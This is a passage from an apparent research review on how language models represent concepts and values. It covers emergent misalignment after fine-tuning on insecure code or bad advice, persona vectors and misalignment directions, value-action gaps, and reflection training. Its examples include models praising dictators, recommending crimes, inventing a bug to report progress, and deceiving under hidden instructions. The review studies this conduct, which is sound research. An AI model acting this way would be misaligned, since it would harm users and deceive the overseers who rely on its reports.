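| Falcon 3 3B | 53.9 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 46.7 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 48.6 | 49.0 | 50.4 | 41.7 |

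Concept training raised the score by 2.4 points on average, but ordinary training on the same text raised it by 0.9, so the concept loss accounts for about 1.5. Training with random sets of words made the scores worse, so loosening the target is not enough on its own. Concept training also did better than training on copies of the text with synonyms swapped in, and better than giving nouns, verbs and adjectives more weight in the ordinary loss.

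The largest model in each family scored lowest after concept training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may encode more of the meaning in their middle layers, which the test didn't use. Concept training slightly improved answers to science and factual questions, but not to common-sense ones. The models became better at predicting nouns, verbs and adjectives, but their overall prediction was a little worse than after ordinary further training.

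The candidates for the sets of equivalents came from the model's own predictions, not from people, and were selected using the model's embeddings or its instruction-tuned version. The training therefore probably rearranged what the models already represented, so that a simple average and a cosine could recover it, rather than teaching them much about which sentences people find similar. Two other results fit this explanation. Applying the concept loss to one word per text worked about as well as applying it to every eligible word. And the earlier training hardly mattered once the models were also trained directly on related and contradictory sentences. Llama 3.2 1B then scored between 80.4 and 80.5 whether it had first trained on real sets, random sets or none.

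Training a model to treat words as equivalent could erase distinctions that moral judgements depend on. "Thrifty" and "stingy" can describe the same shopper, and "killed" and "murdered" the same death, but the words in each pair express different judgements. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could extend concepts too far, but none of their tests was designed to measure this for values.

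### Learning from people's choices

Human judgements can also serve as the training signal. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, did this for models that classify or describe pictures. They began with the odd-one-out choices in THINGS and fitted a linear transformation that made one model's vectors predict them. This "teacher" was right 61.7% of the time, where the best possible score was about 66.7%. It then judged a large number of new triplets of photographs, far more than people could have judged, and other models learned to reproduce its probabilities:

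$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\text{pairs}}p\,\ln\frac{p}{q}+\mu\,\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$$

For each triplet, $p$ is the teacher's probability that a given pair belongs together and $q$ is the other model's. The last term penalises weights $\theta$ that move far from their original values $\theta^*$, to preserve what the model had already learned. For photographs of a dog, a lizard and a fern, the teacher might assign probabilities of 0.7 to dog and lizard, 0.2 to lizard and fern, and 0.1 to dog and fern. A model that relies on colour and texture might assign the same pairs 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The first term is then 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) = 0.63, and it falls to 0 as the model's probabilities approach the teacher's.

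The example resembles a real case in which one of the original models placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of some plants and fruits, and training moved them closer to other animals. To measure such changes, the researchers collected new choices from 473 people. On triplets from broadly different categories, the original models matched the majority choice 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The trained models matched it 66% to 69% of the time. A single participant agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time, so the trained models predicted the majority choice better than a typical participant did. The models improved less on fine distinctions within a category.

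The trained models also tended to be uncertain about the triplets that took people longest to decide. Agreement with people had some practical use beyond the similarity tests, since accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons when the models had to learn categories from one labelled picture each.

Unlike the sets of synonyms, these choices gave the models information from people. But nearly all of that information came through the teacher, so the other models could also learn the teacher's mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues think a similar method might help language models, which learn mainly to distinguish the next word from close alternatives and may represent broader relations less well.

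The method could be tried on deeds instead of objects. People would probably pair returning a lost wallet with giving blood and leave out stealing a wallet, even though two of the deeds involve wallets. Wynn and colleagues found that simulated agents learned human values more easily when they judged similarities of this kind more as humans do. The researchers would have to decide whose choices to use, because averaging them could hide disagreements about fairness, just as an average direction does. Even a model that learned the grouping perfectly could still advise someone to keep a lost wallet.

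### Rewarding closeness to a described goal

A more direct approach is to describe the desired conduct in a sentence, embed the sentence, and reward a model for outputs with similar embeddings. Developers would then not have to collect ratings. But a text's embedding can be similar to that of a description of honesty even if the text is not honest.

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, one for how much a text talks about honesty and one for how much it reveals about a car's worn brakes. The goal, "Honestly tell the customer that the brakes are worn", is at (4, 3). A sales pitch about the garage's tradition of honesty, which reveals nothing about the brakes, is at (1, 0). The warning "Pads nearly gone, don't drive it" is at (0, 1). The cosine similarity with the goal is 4/5 = 0.8 for the pitch and 3/5 = 0.6 for the warning, so the pitch gets the higher reward.

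Subtracting a contrasting description helps. If "Honestly tell the customer that the brakes are fine" is at (4, −3), the difference between the two descriptions is (0, 6). The pitch has a projection of 0 onto this direction and the warning has a projection of 1, so the warning correctly ranks higher. But an output that repeats the goal is at (4, 3), with a projection of 3 and a cosine similarity of 1, so it scores higher than the warning on both measures. Because reinforcement learning searches for the highest-scoring outputs, a model trained this way might learn to recite its instructions.

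The concept training experiment offers some indirect evidence, because it used embedding similarity to decide which words earned credit. In the earlier example, "good" and "bad" had a similarity of 0.8, so they would count as equivalents with a cut-off of 0.75. Yet word sets built from embeddings raised similarity scores by 2.4 points, nearly as much as the 2.5 points from sets chosen by an instruction-tuned model. Embedding similarity may therefore be good enough to filter a list of plausible words, at least for improving similarity scores.

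Embedding similarity is harder to use as a reward. Zhang and colleagues fixed their sets before training, limited their size and had people check a sample. With a similarity reward, the model being trained writes the candidates and gets better at writing the ones the embedding overrates. Such candidates could be common, since Cho and colleagues found that one embedding model's direction for good grammar followed moral content more closely than grammar. A developer would at least need to check high-scoring outputs with a measure that doesn't use the same embedding.

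### Can training make concepts collapse?

Later training might also damage concepts that a model has already learned. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (Ashoff and Rodu, 2026) reports "concept collapse", in which words lose their particular relations and become equally distant from one another. The title also mentions "checkpoint dynamics", but the collapse and the checkpoints come from separate experiments on different models, so the results don't show that concepts collapsed from one saved stage of training to the next.

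Ashoff and Rodu caused the collapse on purpose. They put an instruction before example sentences for "break", "cut", "run", "play" and related words, saying that the word means "to go to an aquarium". They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) with these texts at several strengths. The stronger the fine-tuning, the more the words' embeddings resembled a set of equally distant points. This shows that their method can detect damage of a known kind, but not that ordinary fine-tuning causes such damage. It is also unclear whether the test sentences still included the aquarium instruction, which could have made their embeddings more alike.

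The checkpoints came from OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developers published 267 saved versions from its training. The researchers compared 30 of these and reported no collapse. During the main stage of training, the arrangement of the words moved away from that of the untrained model, though not steadily. In the later stage, the arrangements varied at first and then settled as the developers reduced the size of each training step to zero. Some settling is expected because small steps hardly change the weights.

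The comparison also ignores which word is at which point. It records the distances at which points join into clusters as the allowed gap grows. For three words at 0, 1 and 4 on a line, clusters join at gaps of 1 and 3, and swapping the words at 0 and 4 changes neither gap. If a model's embeddings for "kind" and "cruel" were swapped, the comparison could therefore show no change. Representational similarity analysis would usually detect the swap because it compares the same pairs of words in both models. Ashoff and Rodu tested no value words and measured only embeddings, not the models' behavior.

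Abootorabi and colleagues found better evidence of a change in values. The match with Schwartz's circle of values was weaker after instruction tuning, though only in one pair of models. A change in behavior would matter more than a weaker match.

### Bad advice that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. When narrow training changes a model's general conduct in this way, it is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

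Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of code, presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Since the code was nearly identical, the model seems to have responded to what the answers implied about the intentions behind them. This is the main reason to think emergent misalignment has something to do with meaning.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers didn't. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than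 absurd ones.

Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and misalignment spread in that model too. A numerical reward contains much less information than a written answer, so they suspect that training draws on a representation the model already has.

To look for one, they compared GPT-4o's activations before and after the bad training, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. They named the strongest one "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them.

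After the training on insecure code, fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the measured misalignment. This suggests that a small amount of training can move a model's general conduct in either direction, which helps in repairing a model but makes it harder to keep one aligned.

### One direction or several?

If all bad training pushes a model in the same direction, developers could watch or block that direction. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity depends on which datasets one compares.

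Their most informative comparison used Qwen2.5 32B and varied both the content and the format of the training data. Some models learned from bad medical advice. Others learned from unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which also cause emergent misalignment even though nobody would call them harmful. Both kinds of content appeared either as conversation or as computer code. Compared with the direction from medical advice in conversation, the cosine similarities were:

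| Training data | Content | Format | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd tastes in conversation | different | same | 0.80 |
| Medical advice as code | same | different | 0.46 |
| Odd tastes as code | different | different | −0.12 |

Content and format both matter, but format seems to matter more. Changing the format reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets tested.

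Li and colleagues also tried to remove misalignment from Olmo 3.1 32B, a model they had trained on bad medical advice. It gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the one found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. A developer who relied on one general misalignment direction could therefore make a model more misaligned.

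The evidence from sparse autoencoder features is similarly mixed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) selected about 30 features in each of four open models because their descriptions suggested traits such as sarcasm or manipulation. About a fifth of these features caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. One made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after bad training. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the disturbance caused by steering itself can't explain these results.

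However, different features caused different kinds of misalignment. One led to dreams of world domination, and another led to rigid rules about how men and women should behave. In two of the models, the features that caused the most misalignment did not reliably suppress it after bad training. Misalignment may be a family of related tendencies, with each dataset strengthening some more than others.

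Models that share a misalignment direction could still produce it in different ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines this by comparing attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, in three badly trained versions of one small model. It distinguishes heads that merely occupy the same place in each version from heads that have the same effect.

### Closeness to the training data

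Li and colleagues offer an explanation that requires no evil persona, which is that a model becomes most misaligned on prompts it already represented as similar to the bad training data. They collected 822 prompts with plausible harmful answers. Before the bad training, they measured how far each prompt's activation was from the average activation of the training prompts. After the training, another model scored how evil the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evil score was −0.73.

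That figure makes individual prompts look more predictable than they are, because the researchers first sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20. Averaging removes most of the variation between prompts. If the correlation among single prompts is $r$, the correlation among averages of $n$ prompts is roughly

$$r_n=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/n}}$$

With $n$ = 20, a correlation of only −0.23 among single prompts produces −0.73 among the averages. Distance therefore predicts which groups of prompts are most affected, but it may not predict which particular question will get a malicious answer. The reported correlation also comes from the layer where it was strongest, although the pattern held in many layers.

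A simple linear model shows why closeness might matter. Suppose a model's tendency to answer harmfully is $w\cdot x$, where $x$ is the prompt's activation, and training on a harmful answer to $x$ adds a small multiple of $x$ to $w$. The tendency on another prompt $x'$ then rises in proportion to $x\cdot x'$. Let the first coordinate of each activation be 2 if the prompt asks for advice and 0 otherwise, and let the second be 1 if it concerns medicine and 0 otherwise. A medical question is then at (2, 1), a question about making money quickly is at (2, 0), and a request for code for a medical database is at (0, 1). The medical question's dot product is 4 with the money question and 1 with the code request, so training on it raises the harmful tendency four times as much for the money question. In this example, training on bad medical advice makes the model more likely to suggest robbing a bank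 because both users are asking for advice, even though no part of the model represents evil in general.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activations on the test prompts before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This fits both the account based on distance and the idea of a persona that some prompts bring out more easily than others.

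To test between the two accounts, Li and colleagues told ordinary models to act evil and checked whether distance also predicted their answers. On average it didn't, with a correlation of −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the badly trained models. But the correlations for the four instructed models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, and in Olmo the instructed and badly trained versions had almost the same correlation. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against personas than the averages suggest.

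### Does misalignment spread along lines of meaning?

The security course is still the best evidence that it does, but the contrast may not hold for all models. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5 14B on each kind of data, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version, which is, if anything, the reverse of the expected result. At the first step of training, the insecure version pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the educational version did. But ordinary friendly chat pushed it harder still, so the push may have little to do with bad intentions.

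Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features that cause misalignment, and found recurring stories about evil characters, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, so the meaning of the training text was not enough on its own. Training did change the models' conduct when a language model had first turned the same content into questions and answers.

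A model that distinguishes describing evil from doing it should react this way, since a novelist who writes about a tyrant isn't recommending tyranny. But the results could also be due to the question-and-answer structure or to some feature of text written by language models. Wang and colleagues likewise found that training on human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the original model was slightly misaligned or the trained model was somewhat incoherent.

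Format and meaning are also hard to separate. A false rule in a function that checks who may donate blood has much the same content as a false answer to a worried donor, but the answer misleads someone who asked for help. Some of the effect that Li and colleagues attribute to format could therefore come from what the model is doing to another person. Researchers could test this by using the same bad medical advice in the same conversational format to answer a patient who wants help and a playwright who wants lines for a quack. If misalignment spreads only from the patient's version, neither the format nor the words of the advice can explain the difference.

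Even so, existing results make it unlikely that models learn each behavior separately. Training a model on one subject changes its behavior on others, and its representations before that training partly predict which ones. Those representations encode format and style as well as meaning, so values may spread from one case to another for reasons people wouldn't consider morally relevant, such as a shared format.

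### Keeping a character fixed during training

If bad training strengthens a character the model can already represent, developers could measure that character and keep it constant. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors for this in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to build one from only a description of a trait. The vector for evil is the model's average activation under instructions to be evil minus its average under instructions to be kind. A developer can then monitor the projection of the model's activations onto this vector during fine-tuning. If the average projection rises from 0.1 to 0.6 while a model is learning to answer questions about cars, the training is changing more than the model's knowledge of cars.

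Subtracting the vector after training can suppress the trait, but it has the usual side effects of steering. Nadaf tested whether blocking the change during training works better. To find out what to block, he gave Qwen2.5 14B identical answers in four subjects, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, so differences in the activations should reflect the described speaker. He summarised the differences in each subject by four directions. The directions from different subjects overlapped far more than expected by chance, and about 82% of what they shared lay outside a similar set of directions for writing style.

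He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the reckless-or-cautious directions from its activations:

$$a'=a-VV^{\top}a$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions, scaled to length 1 and at right angles. With a single direction, this is the ablation that removed the moral component of an activation. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, and the answers became more coherent. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Removing the directions from the weight updates instead of the activations didn't help either. Three attempts to edit the weights after training also left the tendency in place.

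The successful method had a serious drawback, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. That behaviour was giving reckless advice, so a constraint on the directions that separate reckless from cautious speakers was almost bound to affect it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the constraint would let a model learn something useful from the same data. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model on car repair notes that contain correct part numbers and reckless safety advice, then checking whether it knows the part numbers and still warns people about worn brakes.

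## When a model reasons in words about a value, does it act on what the words mean?

A model that can define honesty may still fail to warn a customer about worn brakes. It might not recognise that honesty applies, or it might note in its reasoning that the customer deserves the truth and then write sales copy that doesn't mention the brakes.

Moral performance means giving right answers, while moral competence is the understanding that would produce them in unfamiliar cases too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) warns that people readily see a mind behind fluent text, even when they know a program wrote it, and calls for separate evidence for each capacity that people attribute to a model. A good essay on Kant's ethics is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice when someone is about to be mistreated.

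### Noticing that a value is at stake

Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, call a system weakly aligned if its outputs fit human values without any understanding of them. Such a system can protect privacy if someone lists the data it must keep secret. Khamassi et al. argue that values like dignity need strong alignment, because nobody can list every way to violate a person's dignity. A strongly aligned system must understand what the values are, reason about what people intend, and represent what actions cause, though it needn't do these things as people do.

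Between September 2023 and February 2024, they tried seven prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Three prompts asked about dignity outright, for example whether a policeman violated an Indian man's dignity by ordering him off a pavement in nineteenth-century South Africa. The chatbots answered all of these well, and could explain why Kant thought that using a person merely as a means violates his dignity. They did much worse when the problem was implicit or harder to see:

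| Request | What the chatbot should notice | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often two servants should take turns holding up a picnic canopy | They are replacing a missing pole | failed | mixed | failed |
| A rental contract for a house on an island hit by an earthquake | The earthquake left every building destroyed or unsanitary | failed | mixed | failed |
| A recipe for a fish from the freezer | The power was off for a week | failed | failed | passed |
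| Advice on subsidies for two charities | The survey's totals are misleading | failed | failed | failed |

Some of these failures are clearer than others. Anyone who understands what a power cut does to a freezer will see that the fish is unsafe. The canopy example is more debatable, because people also pay waiters to carry trays, and many people would probably suggest a schedule for the servants too.

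The charity prompt mainly tests statistics. Among the elderly, 87% of those visited by a charity felt that society respected their dignity, compared with 60% of the rest. Among the young, the figures were 100% and 98%. But the totals were 88% for everyone visited and 94% for everyone else, because the charities mostly visited the elderly, who generally felt less respected. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Copilot counts as failing because it also interpreted the totals, but it compared the groups within each charity correctly and suggested keeping the subsidies.

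Gemini's answers to the canopy prompt varied between attempts. It once proposed sharing the work with the family, once gave a schedule, and once rejected the whole arrangement as an affront to the servants' dignity. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of what a model can recognise. Changing one fact at a time would be more informative. A competent model's answer should change if the power cut lasted ten minutes, because the fish would then be safe, but not if the cook went to Lisbon instead of Honolulu. New versions would also be a fairer test of current models, which may have been trained on the published scenarios.

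### A dictionary of next words

Khamassi and colleagues blame the failures partly on learning from word statistics alone. They adapt John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following rules in English, so people outside think he understands Chinese. In their version, he has only a dictionary that gives the probability of each next word after any sequence of words. He has no rules about what people intend or what their actions cause, so he might write a fine sentence about dignity without being able to tell when someone is threatening another person's dignity.

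This version is clearer than Searle's about what is missing, but it is less clear that language models are like the man. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, sequences of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. No model could store such a dictionary, so a language model has to calculate its predictions more compactly. That calculation might include a model of causes and intentions, and only experiments can show whether it does.

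They also looked up the nearest neighbours of value words in an OpenAI embedding model. The neighbours of "fairness" included "fair" and "justice", but also "unfair" and "farness". "Arrogance" was among the 25 nearest to "dignity". "Unfair" is unsurprising because opposites often have similar embeddings, but "farness" resembles "fairness" only in spelling. But these are embeddings of single words without context, so they can't explain why a chatbot overlooked the servants at the picnic.

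### Do models choose what they claim to value?

People often act against the values they profess, which psychologists call the value-action gap. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for the same gap in language models. They combined 12 countries, 11 topics such as health and religion, and 56 values into 7,392 cases. For each case, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. A model stated how far it agreed with the value and, in a separate task, chose between the two actions.

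GPT-4o-mini had the best overall score, 0.56 out of 1, and GPT-3.5 had the worst, 0.18. These scores make the gap look larger than it is. If a model rejects a value in both tasks in $b$ cases, and its answers conflict in $m$ cases, the score is

$$F_1=\frac{2b}{2b+m}$$

GPT-4o-mini's answers conflicted in 1,144 cases, so a score of 0.56 means that $b$ was about 740. The formula leaves out the remaining 5,500 or so cases, in which the model accepted the value both times. If those are included, its answers matched in 85% of cases. But two unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions of acceptance would match in about 71% of cases, so the model's statements and choices were only moderately linked.

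Some of the conflicts may also be harmless. In the example for health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power but chose to decide which doctor the family sees and to make sure everyone complies. Someone who dislikes power might choose this out of concern for the family's health. An action can express several values but is labeled with only one in the dataset.

People show this gap too. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models and 55 people a values questionnaire and scenarios based on requests for advice on Reddit. The correlation between the values they reported and the values behind their choices was about 0.4 for people and 0.3 for models. Correlations between different models' choices were close to 1, while those between people's choices ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Differences between models on a questionnaire may therefore hardly affect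 the advice they give.

Choosing a written option still differs greatly from carrying out a task. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tested four models on the same items both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks for an agent, and found strikingly different values in the two formats. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured effort by telling models to send money to a recipient with a tool that always returned an error, then counting how often they tried again. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make more attempts for recipients they had said they liked more, with correlations of 0.62, 0.50 and 0.42 respectively.

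What a model states can predict, at least in part, what it does. In this case, the user would be better off if the model didn't act on what it stated, because the instruction was to send the money regardless of the recipient. Closing the value-action gap helps only if people want the model to act on those values.

### Does reasoning first close the gap?

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) used 4,941 requests for advice to test whether a model follows its stated values more closely when it reasons about them before answering. The model first rated whether its advice should encourage or discourage each of Schwartz's ten basic values. It then answered the request both directly and after four steps of written reasoning. Other models judged which values the answers expressed. The table shows how well the expressed values matched the stated ones on a sample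 of 500 requests.

| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

In three of the four models, reasoning made the answers match the stated values less closely. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, the appearance of principled reasoning without the conduct to match, but the effect is small. Their other measure totals the differences between a model's answers and its stated values over the ten values, counting a change from "encourage" to not mentioning a value as one point. GPT-4o's total was 3.4 points without reasoning and 3.6 with it, a difference equal to about one extra omission in every five answers.

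GPT-4o often considered power, achievement and excitement in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. This may not be a failure, because deliberation is supposed to drop some considerations. Someone deciding whether to move for a job might think about the prestige and conclude that it matters less than being near a sick parent. To show that the deliberation had gone wrong, one would have to find answers that recommend the opposite of what the reasoning concluded.

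They also tried repairing the answers, and found that rewriting the final answer to fit the stated values worked better than revising the reasoning. They take this as a sign that alignment has to be enforced on the action itself. But the program that guided the rewriting detected values with the same method that scored the result, so editing the answer directly was almost certain to raise the score, whether or not the advice improved.

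### Values from a prompt and values from training

Developers can put a value into a prompt or train the model until it expresses the value unasked. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) called these prompted and intrinsic values and asked whether a model represents them in the same way. They ran 26,334 real user queries through several open models, once with no special instructions and once with a profile such as "You value Stimulation". They then subtracted average activations in each condition to get an intrinsic and a prompted direction for each of the ten basic values.

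The prompted and intrinsic directions for a value partly overlapped. Their shared part seems to carry the value's meaning, since the shared directions for the ten values formed roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts, while the differences between prompted and intrinsic directions didn't. Steering with either direction made Qwen2.5 7B express the value more, and directions found in English also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

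Han and colleagues tested what each direction adds by removing its overlap with the other and steering with what remained. The table shows the average gain across the five languages.

| Steering with | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Written answers (scored 0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic direction | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted direction | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic direction without the overlap | 0.47 | 0.48 |
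| Prompted direction without the overlap | 1.62 | 0.52 |

They conclude that prompted directions are more powerful than intrinsic ones because they contain extra information. On the questionnaire, the prompted direction kept 73% of its effect and the intrinsic one only 27% without the overlap between them, but in written answers both kept about half. The extra power may therefore have more to do with choosing the expected answer on a questionnaire than with expressing a value.

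Much of what prompting adds is the same for every value. Subtracting each intrinsic direction from its prompted counterpart gave ten differences that pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Steering along the average of these differences also made models follow other instructions more closely, including instructions to answer harmful requests, so prompting seems to add largely a general tendency to follow instructions.

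Steering with intrinsic directions led to more varied wording than steering with prompted ones. When steered towards achievement, the model often used "work" and "project" with the intrinsic direction, but "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted one. Some neurons specific to the intrinsic direction responded to stories of effort and setbacks that never name the value, while neurons specific to the prompted direction responded more to definitions and keywords.

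Variety and obedience may not come from separate mechanisms, though. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector represents a value and the second represents obedience to instructions, with the intrinsic direction at (1, 0) and the prompted one at (1, 1). Removing the overlap from the prompted direction leaves (0, 1), which is only obedience. Removing it from the intrinsic direction leaves (0.5, −0.5), which points away from obedience, although the original direction had no obedience component. The more varied wording could therefore come from the model following its instructions less closely.

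These results affect how developers should use a written constitution, a document that sets out the principles a model should follow. If the constitution is only in the prompt, the model follows it partly because it tends to obey prompts, so it may also obey a later instruction that conflicts with the constitution. The model may also respond to the constitution's vocabulary and miss a case like the canopy, where nobody mentions dignity. Training a model to apply the principles when they aren't in the prompt should help with both problems, but developers would have to test the model on cases that don't use the constitution's words.

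### Finding the concepts a model is ready to put into words

A model's activations may contain concepts that appear in neither its prompt nor its answer. Gurnee and colleagues developed a way to read some of them, called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in an activation would change the model's final-layer vectors at the same position and all later ones. They averaged this over a thousand texts:

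$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{score}(y)=u_y\cdot J_\ell h_\ell$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $t'$ is the same or a later position, and $u_y$ is the output vector of token $y$. The full method also rescales $J_\ell h_\ell$ before computing the score. Suppose a middle layer stores "spider" along the second axis, at (0, 2), but the output vector for "spider" is (1, 0). Their dot product is 0, so comparing them directly would not detect "spider". If later layers usually map the second axis to the first, $J_\ell$ moves the activation to (2, 0), and the score is 2. Averaging over many texts picks out what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, at that position or a later one.

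Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. A model that only looked up the next word in a table would have no such intermediate step. When the researchers swapped the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

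The lens vectors account for less than 10% of the variation in activations but a large share of the effect on reasoning. In a further test, the researchers found a vector for each hidden concept by other means and split it into a part that lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the lens part from changing in response.

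Many tasks don't depend on these concepts. When the researchers swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" while the model was working on a Spanish text, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in the language of the text, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. A well-practised habit, good or bad, might likewise not depend on anything the lens can show. The lens also lists only single-token concepts and doesn't show how they relate, so "guard", "harm" and "prisoner" wouldn't reveal who harmed whom.

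The lens also shows a model recognising a danger that nobody has pointed out. A user says that they took Tylenol, 1,000 milligrams in one version of the message and 8,000 in the other, and that the pain is gone. While the model was still reading this sentence, the lens showed "safe" for the ordinary dose and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. For the base model, it showed words like "pain" and "feels" at both doses. The frozen fish example required the same kind of recognition, but this model is much newer, and a large dose of a well-known drug is an easier clue than a power cut.

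### Training on reflections that nobody asks for

If a model reasons with concepts it could put into words, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with counterfactual reflection training. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin ten thousand tasks, cut off each transcript partway through, and asked the model to reflect, for instance on the most honest thing to do next. The model wrote its reflections using twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution. The researchers then trained it to write the same reflections without the principles, but never trained it on the actions themselves.

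The researchers tested the trained model in two kinds of situation, without asking it to reflect. In one, the transcript showed an agent that had found no software bugs and so had created one, and the model had to report on its progress. In the other, the model played a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as by exaggerating legal risks to get larger fees. A language model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). They also repeated the tests after removing the lens vectors for words such as "ethical" and "truth", which had become more active in training.

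| Test | Original model | After training | Original, words removed | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

For the made-up bug, removing the words cut the trained model's advantage from 0.18 to 0.03, so nearly all of the improvement depended on them. This is the best evidence so far that a model can act on the value words it has learned to use. For the hidden instruction, removing the words made both models less honest but reduced the trained model's advantage only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of that improvement must have come from something else. The researchers suggest it came from concepts missing from their word list or from changes that the lens doesn't capture.

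They don't know how widely the method works or whether it could teach anything more specific than considering ethical principles. Training another copy on reflections about, say, saving time would help show how much of the gain comes from the ethical content. Training a model to write principled reflections also makes those reflections poorer evidence of how it will behave, so developers need to judge it by its actions.

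### Do the words in written reasoning keep their meaning?

Current models often write out long reasoning before they answer, which developers train them to do with reinforcement learning. This reasoning is useful for checking a model's values only if it influences the answer, which researchers call faithfulness, and if its words mean what a reader thinks they mean. Even if a model's answer depends heavily on its reasoning, the model could use "honest" in a different sense from the reader.

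Rewarding only the final answer does nothing to keep the words' ordinary meaning. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several texts $y_i$, each including the reasoning and the answer, and training changes its weights in proportion to

$$\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$$

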